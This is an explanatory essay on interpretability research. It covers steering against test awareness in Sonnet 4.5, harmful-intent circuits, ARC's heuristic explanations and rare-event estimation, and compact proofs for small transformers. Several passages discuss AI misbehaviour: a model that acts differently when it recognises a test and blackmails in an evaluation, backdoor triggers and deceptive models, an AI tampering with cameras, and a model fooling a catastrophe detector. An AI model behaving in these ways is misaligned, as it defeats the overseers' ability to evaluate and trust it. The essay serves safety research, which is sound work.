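It is also unclear how much of the 8% was there before the steering. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could create bad behaviour as well as reveal it. The team doubts that this happened, but also reports that several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have left the model aware that it was being tested, or the vector that led to blackmail may have had an additional effect. Since the results fit both explanations, they are stronger evidence that the original test was unreliable than for any particular rate.

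Those who want fuller understanding also object to this case. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, compares such fixes to repairing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. A reader of Gao's essay adds that optimisation pressure limits how useful such tools can be.

The pragmatic reply is to keep testing. Google DeepMind studies suppression on current models because they are the best available stand-ins for future ones, and it expects to find better methods by repeating such tasks. This works as long as failures are visible. In Sonnet 4.5 the problem was fairly easy to see because the model often wrote that it was being tested. A later model that recognised tests without writing so could also score 0%, and its written reasoning would give researchers no reason to look further.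 Lindsey argues for monitoring internal activity partly because of this danger, but a monitor that researchers don't understand could also fail without anyone noticing.

### Harmful intent in 129 questions

Anthropic's second example goes further into the mechanism. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why a model gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of the plain questions correctly, but only 62 (48.1%) when the statements of harmful intent were added.

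Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was not reliably picking the wrong option. It might have lost the information about which option was correct, or had it and failed to use it. To find out, Goel and colleagues looked at a feature that normally becomes active on the correct option. The feature was weaker under harmful intent, but in 93% of cases it was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model still had the information.

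They then examined the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and the resulting scores determine how much it reads from each one. If each vector is written as a sum of features plus a remainder, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms that involve the remainders. Researchers can then see which pairs raise a head's attention to an option and which lower it.

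On plain questions, a query feature for "needs an answer" matches a key feature for "correct answer", which raises the attention score. When a question has harmful intent, a query feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" also interacts with key features that detect harm, which lowers the score. In one typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Attention to the two options became similar, and the wrong one often received slightly more.

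The researchers tested this account by steering against only the "refuse and redirect" feature. Accuracy rose to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention.

Other interventions worked less well. Suppressing the harm-detecting feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The remainder terms also interact with the refusal feature, and Goel and colleagues have not worked out how. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

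The study gives a persuasive explanation of this behaviour on these questions. It rules out two plausible alternatives, that the model no longer knows the answer and that a late layer flips an answer the heads had selected correctly. But the researchers measured the recovery on the same 129 questions they had used to find the feature, and they studied only one model and one format. They also found signs of similar interactions when a user lists medical symptoms or asks for help with a fake invoice. This suggests that the mechanism is more general, but doesn't show how general it is.

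With this explanation, a developer would have a good answer to why Haiku was getting such questions wrong, and a place to intervene. The developer would need much more to promise that the model never withholds a correct answer, because some other mechanism might cause withholding in free-form text, where the unexplained remainder terms might also matter more.

### Hidden structure, self-repair and negative heads

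Neither case shows whether researchers could extend such explanations to every input with more work. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that they could not, addressing three versions of the ambitious goal in turn.

In the first version, a person understands a model well enough to answer any question about it. The commenter thinks this is impossible because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it all. A weaker version gives the person plenty of time for each question, so they can look up only the relevant detail. But a perfect answer also requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns it, so the person again has to account for the whole model, however narrow the question.

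That argument is convincing for a person working alone, but weaker against a proof checked by a computer, which can go through far more detail. An answer also doesn't always require understanding the rest of the network, because it may be enough to show that the rest can't change the output by more than some amount. It is unclear whether showing this is feasible in practice.

The weakest version requires only good heuristic arguments, which would make answers more robust than pragmatic methods do but wouldn't prove anything. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice.

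Self-repair happens when researchers ablate a component and later components make up for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for the main Name Movers. Suppose a head contributes 3 points to a logit difference of 3.5, and backups supply 2.8 points when it is ablated. The logit difference then drops by only 0.2, so the head looks unimportant even though it normally supplies most of the difference. The backups look unimportant too, because removing them while the main head is intact changes little.

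To detect self-repair, researchers have to ablate components in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Self-repair also prevents researchers from getting clean information from interventions, which is one reason Google DeepMind gives for why complete reverse-engineering looks out of reach.

The indirect-object circuit has a few negative heads, which lower the score of the answer that the rest of the network raises, possibly because this keeps the model from being too confident, which training penalises heavily when the answer is wrong. Because of these heads, the output is a small difference between large opposing effects. If some heads add 5 points and others subtract 3, the result is 2. An explanation that puts these effects at 4.5 and 3.3, an error of 10% in each, predicts 1.2, which is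 40% too low. The balance might shift on a different input, and an explanation that left out the negative heads would not predict the change.

The two phenomena can also combine. If a negative head responds to how strongly earlier heads promote an answer, it will suppress that answer less when researchers remove those heads, which again hides part of the earlier heads' effect.

The commenter adds that anyone who falls back on heuristic arguments may as well call the work pragmatic, and suspects that the two sides mostly agree about what to do next. Another reader asks about a compromise in which researchers divide all the relevant data into small regions and find a separate explanation for each. Together, these distribution-bound explanations would come close to a worst-case one, but only if somebody could show that the regions cover all the relevant data and that each explanation holds throughout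 its region.

Self-repair is mainly a problem for researchers who study a network by removing parts of it. A method that calculated a model's behaviour from its weights would not have to infer a head's importance from an ablation. It would still have to include the backups and the negative heads, and estimate their effects with errors smaller than the already small difference between those effects.

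## The case for heuristic explanations in place of proof

ARC is trying to build a method for deducing from a network's weights how often the network will behave in a given way, including ways too rare to appear in any test. This would provide much of the assurance people want from worst-case explanations, but ARC doesn't expect to get that assurance by proving things about large networks.

### What a proof has to rule out

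The parts of a network interact in an enormous number of ways, and most of these interactions have little to do with any given behaviour. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that a proof must still account for all of them. Each interaction adds an error term, and unless somebody can prove that the errors follow a helpful pattern, the proof must assume that they combine in the worst way.

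Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.001. If they all push in the same direction, they change the output by 10. If their directions are unrelated, most cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. About 0.1 is the sensible guess when the effects don't seem to be coordinated, but a proof can't use it without ruling out coordination.

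It is hard to prove that something has no structure. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although almost everyone believes it. ARC gives another example from an image-recognition network, where a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. Anyone who looks at the connecting weights would conclude that the earlier neuron drives the later one. A proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the effect. ARC would assume that none does until somebody finds one.

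### The presumption of independence

ARC uses the term "heuristic explanation" for an estimate based on the structure people have pointed out and on the assumption that there is no more. The estimate changes if more structure turns up. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the rule behind such estimates. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the best guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages, E[X] × E[Y]. Every other step in the argument is ordinary deduction.

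The rule is already common in number theory. Terence Tao used it in 2012 to argue for the abc conjecture, according to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Christiano and his co-authors illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both are true for about one number in 85, so the hundred numbers after 10,000 should contain about one pair.

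Accounting for divisibility changes the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with smaller corrections for other divisors, this raises the expected number of pairs by about 30%. The same starting assumption also predicts about one pair of primes x and x + 1 in that range, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the corrected estimate is zero.

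The argument also predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, but the best proven result is much weaker. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 had set a new record by proving that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186.

A small logic circuit shows how the rule goes wrong. The circuit has three input bits and ends in an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Christiano and colleagues work forward from the inputs, treating every gate as independent, and estimate that each input to the XOR is 1 with probability 3/8. The circuit should then output 1 with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates that feed the XOR share an input, so they tend to agree. A better estimator would have to track that correlation.

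Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes any set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and in 2022 they knew of no program with all six. Valid arguments could make even a good program's guess worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1. With no other information, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the new guess is further off than the old one.

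This matters for safety because someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. Heuristic explanations therefore lack the resistance to gaming that Gross values in proofs.

### Counting surprise in bits

To search for good explanations automatically, ARC needs a way to score them. Its proposal, surprise accounting, uses the standard measure of surprise from information theory, in which an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit. The score is a sum, and lower is better:

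total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left once the explanation is known

The surprise in the explanation counts the network features that happened to be just right. Without this term, an explanation could account for anything by listing enough coincidences.

ARC works through another circuit, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The same eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the final output seems to be TRUE whatever the inputs are.

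Eight binary inputs give 2⁸ = 256 cases. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying that it is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, so the two carry opposite values and their correlation is −1. In later layers, both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. When opposite signals pass through a pair of gates, they stay opposite if one gate is an AND and the other an OR, but the opposition disappears if the gates are the same type. As long as the gates seem random, the correlation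 halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs of wires and takes 15 bits to describe, so it is barely worth including.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. It means the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR is too, and no surprise is left.

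| What the explanation covers | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, but the method can still score the two before it, which are not. ARC doesn't expect to get below 23 bits, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding a negated copy, which leaves no other pattern to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

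Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle for choosing the model that gives the shortest summary of some data. Under that principle, the best model of the 256 outputs would be a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the explanation has to show why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE.

An unresolved objection to the method is that the score depends on which other circuits ARC compares the circuit with. The final OR gate adds 1 bit only because ARC compares the circuit with others made of AND and OR gates. If all 16 possible gates with two inputs were equally likely, identifying the OR would take 4 bits, matching the seven pairs of gates would take 28, and the full explanation would total 47 bits instead of 23. ARC concedes that its choice of comparison, which it calls a reference class, is somewhat arbitrary. In this example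 the full explanation scores better than the alternatives either way. In a real network nobody knows which reference class is right, and the choice could determine which of two explanations scores better. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as an informal framework that lacks many details.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete goal. It starts from a simple training scheme in which a separate system, the catastrophe detector, classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers look for the kinds of input most likely to lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to make such outputs less likely. A clever model might fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem. Even with a perfect detector, developers would need to know how likely a catastrophe is, and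 sampling takes far too long when the probability is tiny.

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If developers can tell from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. They could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million runs in total, whereas measuring the probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

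This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger appeared in one input in 10 million and made all three true, each condition could still be true for only one input in a million, but the probability of a catastrophe would be at least 10⁻⁷, which is 100 billion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Backdoors and deceptive models are worrying because they could produce correlations like this. An estimate from the weights can therefore bound the probability of a rare event only if the search for structure was thorough enough to find such a trigger. Even then, it gives a probability over some distribution of inputs, not a guarantee for each input.

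ARC wants an estimator that is never worse than sampling. The matching sampling principle, as the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* puts it, is the conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, a "mechanistic algorithm" can estimate at least as well. In ARC's fuller statement, every network has an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

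- it takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times;
- its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
- it is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to match 10,000 samples. To stop the explanation from containing the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network and averages the error over them.

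ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose an estimator is given only an argument that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs in a row. A sampling method would estimate the average at about 1, but a mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, because it has no basis for generalising to the others without an explanation.

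ARC uses a hypothetical logic circuit to show why a cautious heuristic estimator could do as well as sampling. The circuit has 100 input bits. A simple argument puts the chance that it outputs 1 at 50%, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If shared inputs cause it, an explanation can identify them. If the difference is due to chance and only 10 of the input bits matter, an explanation can identify those bits, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations of their values.

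But matching sampling would not be enough for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, the variance is about p, and the conjecture allows a typical error of ε√p. This error is smaller than p only if the estimator has time for more than 1/p runs, which is the original problem again. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network, including those with no structure, will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

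People don't need to be able to read a heuristic explanation. ARC expects it to be a mathematical object that an algorithm uses to compute estimates, and it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. The limits of human memory, which make a complete account of a model look impossible to some researchers, are therefore not an obstacle. The same explanations could also support mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag when a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason.

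ARC would build the explanation as the network learns, by running a second algorithm alongside training. ARC thinks this might take about as much computation as training does, and considers doubling the total a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### Whether every behaviour has an explanation

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC thinks one does because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, there ought to be a way to understand why, even if nobody could prove it.

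The principle doesn't cover every pattern, because some occur by chance. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, considers possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% probability. There are about 1,000 of them, so around ten should occur by chance, and only an excess over that needs an explanation.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. For a circuit with 3n bits of input and output, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of them has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should do so, and the chance that none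 does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has no such cases, because it turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property, but rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits. The program may sometimes be wrong, so the explanations it accepts are not proofs. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

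Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show when wide, untrained networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so that a coincidence among the outputs would be surprising. The activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input, has to average zero when that input follows a standard normal distribution. They think that if the original conjecture is true, rare behaviours probably leave structure that interpretability can detect. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models probably contain some. ARC says that refuting the conjecture might lead it to change direction.

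A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 offered a possible counterexample to ARC's principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s where any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians believe that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason why. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and others, working with Claude, found examples for every such size up to 2000 that had lacked one. These examples make the belief more plausible but don't supply the reason that ARC's principle requires.

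### Christiano's bets and a former colleague's objections

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He thinks the approach's success depends mainly on two bets.

Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. People have eventually understood nearly every surprising result in mathematics and physics. By contrast, anyone can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate from its weights. Christiano thinks this is because models are more complex than other computational systems, not because they are different in kind.

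The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If gradient descent can discover a complicated behaviour, a similar search might discover its explanation. He gives this bet less than even odds. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and says that a failure would quite possibly become clear within 6 to 12 months.

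The former ARC researcher is much more pessimistic and in 2025 put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero. The main objection concerns facts that a model picks up from its training data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world. Nothing inside the network explains those events, so an explanation has to take the fact as given. But it could then also take as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, which would miss a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

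At the time, ARC planned to score explanations by how well they covered the important behaviours, and to use a search with a limited budget to choose what to explain. The former researcher doubted that anyone could write such a scoring rule. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding the theory that connects them. A search for deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the deception. A defender of the plan replied that ordinary training must also settle what the model memorises and what it derives, and somehow does so. But training only has to improve performance, while the search has to find scheming even if it doesn't affect performance.

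Explanations that appeal to goals cause similar trouble. "The staff want the shelves to be full, and they are competent" is a good explanation of why a shop has food. But if an AI is guarding a diamond, "it wants the cameras to show the diamond, and it is competent" would be equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

There is also a practical difficulty, because the explanation has to develop alongside the model from the start of training. A company that kept adapting an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch.

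One of ARC's researchers agreed at the time that no realistic application could avoid the problem of facts learned from data. ARC has since changed its plan and now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, taking as given only facts about where the data come from. ARC once thought it might have to accept the value of a queen in chess without explanation, but it now expects to deduce how much losing the queen reduces a particular program's chance of beating a particular opponent.

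ARC also prefers the facts it takes as given to be simple, such as "Obama" following "Barack". "This model always behaves well when asked" is not simple enough, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The search no longer has to choose what to explain, since a single explanation about as large as the network should cover all the structure the network learned. The estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

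This answers better where to draw the line, but ARC admits that it makes the plan more ambitious. ARC has not shown that it can separate facts about the data from the model's own computation. It expects to test this fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, so this answer depends on the bet that Christiano gives less than even odds.

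## What it costs to prove a bound over all inputs

The Alignment Research Center doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks, but it funded the study that shows most clearly what such proofs require. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered very small transformers and used what they learned to prove how accurate the models are over every possible input. They wanted compact proofs, which take far less computation to check than running the model on every input.

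### The largest of four numbers

Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no MLP block. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, few enough that the researchers could run the models on all of them for comparison. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the models got 99.92% of all inputs right.

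Gross and colleagues worked out how one model solves the task, then confirmed that the others do it in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 7, 40, 39, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 gets almost all the rest, so the copied signal for 40 is much stronger.

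Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### A proof as a program

Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model and recording every step completes the proof. The argument is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

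The fastest valid program outputs a lower bound of 0 on every model's accuracy. The most thorough one runs the model on every input and outputs the exact accuracy. There are options in between that also require no understanding of the model. For example, running it on half the inputs proves a bound of about 50% if it gets those right. An explanation helps if it leads to a better bound than running the model on some of the inputs would, for the same amount of computation.

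Such a proof is also a kind of ablation. It in effect gives the unexplained parts whatever values would hurt the model most, rather than zeros, averages or values from another input. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If the right answer still scores highest, it doesn't depend on the unexplained parts. Pessimal ablation can't miss a component that matters on only one input in a thousand, as average faithfulness can, because it assumes the component's most harmful value on every input.

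A lower bound on accuracy is weaker than a guarantee for each input. A bound of 95% proves nothing about the remaining 5% of inputs, which is more than 800,000 sequences. However, the program computes the bound by dividing the inputs into cases and certifying whole cases, so it also identifies inputs on which the model is certainly right. Gross said on the AXRP podcast that the same strategy could be used to give some cases extra weight or to require no failures at all, though the resulting bounds might be much worse.

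### Accuracy against computation

The team tried 102 proof strategies on each model. The results below are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | What it uses about the model | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The head finds the answer by attending to one number | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also depends mainly on a number's size | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
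| Quadratic, except for copying | The matrices behind attention also have a few dominant patterns | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force and weakens the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 weakens the bound by another 25 points.

The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here, 64 numbers). It works because the attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). To certify 12, 7, 40, 39, the program needs to check only the sequences built from 40, 39 and 12, and those built from 40, 39 and 7. There are at most 64³,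 or about 260,000, combinations of three numbers. The program also assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers, which reduces the computation but loosens the bound.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it groups together all the numbers well below the largest and treats each as the most harmful of them. It counts any sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. It also bounds parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser than necessary.

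Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the last number in the sequence. For some last numbers, one part contributes +10 and the other −10, and for the rest the signs are reversed. The total is always 0, but a program that finds each part's minimum separately gets −10 twice, so its lower bound on the total is −20. The researchers avoid much of this underestimate by moving one part's average contribution to the other part before taking the minimums. This raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

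Proofs that use more understanding therefore tend to give looser bounds, because they leave out more detail to save work. But among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found that models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds. This supports their view that the bound measures how faithful an explanation is. The correlation was moderate even for the type of proof that showed it most clearly (R² = 0.41).

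### From four numbers to twenty

Each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64. With 20 numbers there are 64²⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁶. Gross and colleagues estimate that running a model on all of them would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁹ operations, 16 times as many as for four numbers, and finishes in under two minutes. It guarantees an average accuracy of 94.1% for models that take five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

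This is good evidence that understanding a model can make an otherwise impossible proof feasible. Sampling is still a better way to estimate accuracy. The researchers' samples put the 20-number models at about 99.5%, much closer to the truth than the proven bound of 88.4%. The proof adds certainty about particular inputs, however rare they are and whoever chooses them. It still leaves more than a tenth of the 10³⁶ inputs uncertified, although the models get most of those right too. Showing that a model never fails on those inputs would take another argument.

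Even cubic growth requires a lot of computation with a realistic vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 10¹⁴ combinations of three tokens. The argument about simpler sequences also applies only to networks with one attention layer and no MLP.

### How small errors make a bound useless

The looser bounds come mostly from structureless error, the small leftover terms with no known pattern. A proof must cover the case where these terms combine in the worst possible way, so the bound gets looser with each stage of the calculation.

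If a stage adds 100 unrelated terms of equal size, the worst-case total is about ten times the typical total. After three such stages, the proven error bound could be 1,000 times too large. If the actual final error is 0.01 and the right answer leads by 5 points, the error is too small to change the model's answer. But the bound would be 10, so the proof couldn't certify that answer. After six stages, the bound would be 10,000.

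Something similar happened in the four-number model. Its attention scores come mainly from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the dominant patterns from each matrix and asked how much the product of the leftovers could change the difference between two scores. In the model they studied most closely, the answer is 1.85. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the real error is only about a quarter of one step in size. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, which the cheapest proofs can't afford to do. The cheaper methods give much larger figures:

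| How the program bounds the leftover error | Bound | Steps in number size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation from the full product | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row by row, after multiplying some of the matrices | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row by row, without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
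| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

(A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

With a bound of 97, the program can't prove that the head gives more weight to 40 than to 27. A bound of 2,732 is too loose to rule anything out, since the numbers span only 63 steps. When the researchers switched from the row-by-row method that multiplies some matrices to the one that multiplies none, the model's guaranteed accuracy fell from 63.5% to 29.3%. The model hadn't changed, and its leftover error was still only 1.85.

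Filan asked why the program shouldn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this wouldn't take too much computation, even in a large model, if the model had only matrices. But large models have nonlinear functions between the matrices, and a program would have to consider all the ways these could interact. That can take as much work as running the model on every input.

Filan also suggested calculating only some randomly chosen entries of the product. Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out what bounds it would give. Sampling could show with little computation that most entries are small, but it could easily miss one large entry. A sample of 64 entries from a 64-by-64 matrix has only a 1 in 64 chance of including any particular entry, so it would probably miss a backdoor planted in one.

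### Proofs for addition and permutations

The four-number models have no MLP block, and MLP blocks contain most of the nonlinear functions that make a large network hard to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer that has one. The transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and wraps round at 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the MLP block's inputs and outputs, and had run the block on every pair of numbers to check that it did what they thought.

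Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral. The model represents numbers as angles, using a few different frequencies. For inputs a and b and a frequency k, a neuron computes roughly ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)], where φ is an angle specific to that neuron and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then contributes to the score of each possible answer c with a weight of about cos(kc + 2φ). Summing over many neurons whose angles are spread around the circle approximates

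∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in the approximation to the area under the curve.

A program can therefore bound the block's error by checking how well the rectangles fit the curve. The slope of the relevant part of the curve is never more than 2, so within 0.03 of the point where a neuron samples it, the curve can change by at most 0.06. The program adds up these possible errors. Its running time grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible inputs, whereas brute force takes time proportional to the number of neurons multiplied by the number of pairs.

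The resulting bound is non-vacuous, meaning it proves the error is smaller than the typical size of the integral. It bounds the MLP block's error, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures for the four-number task. Gross told Filan that the bounds are "kind of bad". In the real model, rectangles that are too high largely offset those that are too low, but the team doesn't know why, and the program has to add the errors as if they never cancelled.

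In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues used proofs to test those explanations as well as their own.

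Their program, V, takes the network's weights θ and a description π of the explanation. It must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ true accuracy

for every π, including false ones. Without this condition, an explanation could get a perfect score by declaring the network 100% accurate. A false explanation can make the bound loose, but it can't make it wrong.

The program first uses the explanation to build an idealised network. In this network, the score of a candidate answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. When z is the right answer, this combination leaves everything in place, so the right answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs, and one quick calculation covers all 14,400 pairs. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and certifies the pairs for which the difference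 is too small to overturn the lead.

The proof runs three times faster than brute force and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the team trained. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful bound on its own, so the proofs distinguished between explanations that had all seemed plausible. The proofs are less informative about the other 55% of networks, because a bound below 95% could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the allowance for error is too large.

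A threefold saving is also much smaller than the cubic proof's factor of 4 million. Gross said that almost all the work in these proofs goes into bounding the difference between the idealised network and the real one. The techniques for bounding it carried over from the four-number models to the other two tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate that part.

### From guarantees to grades

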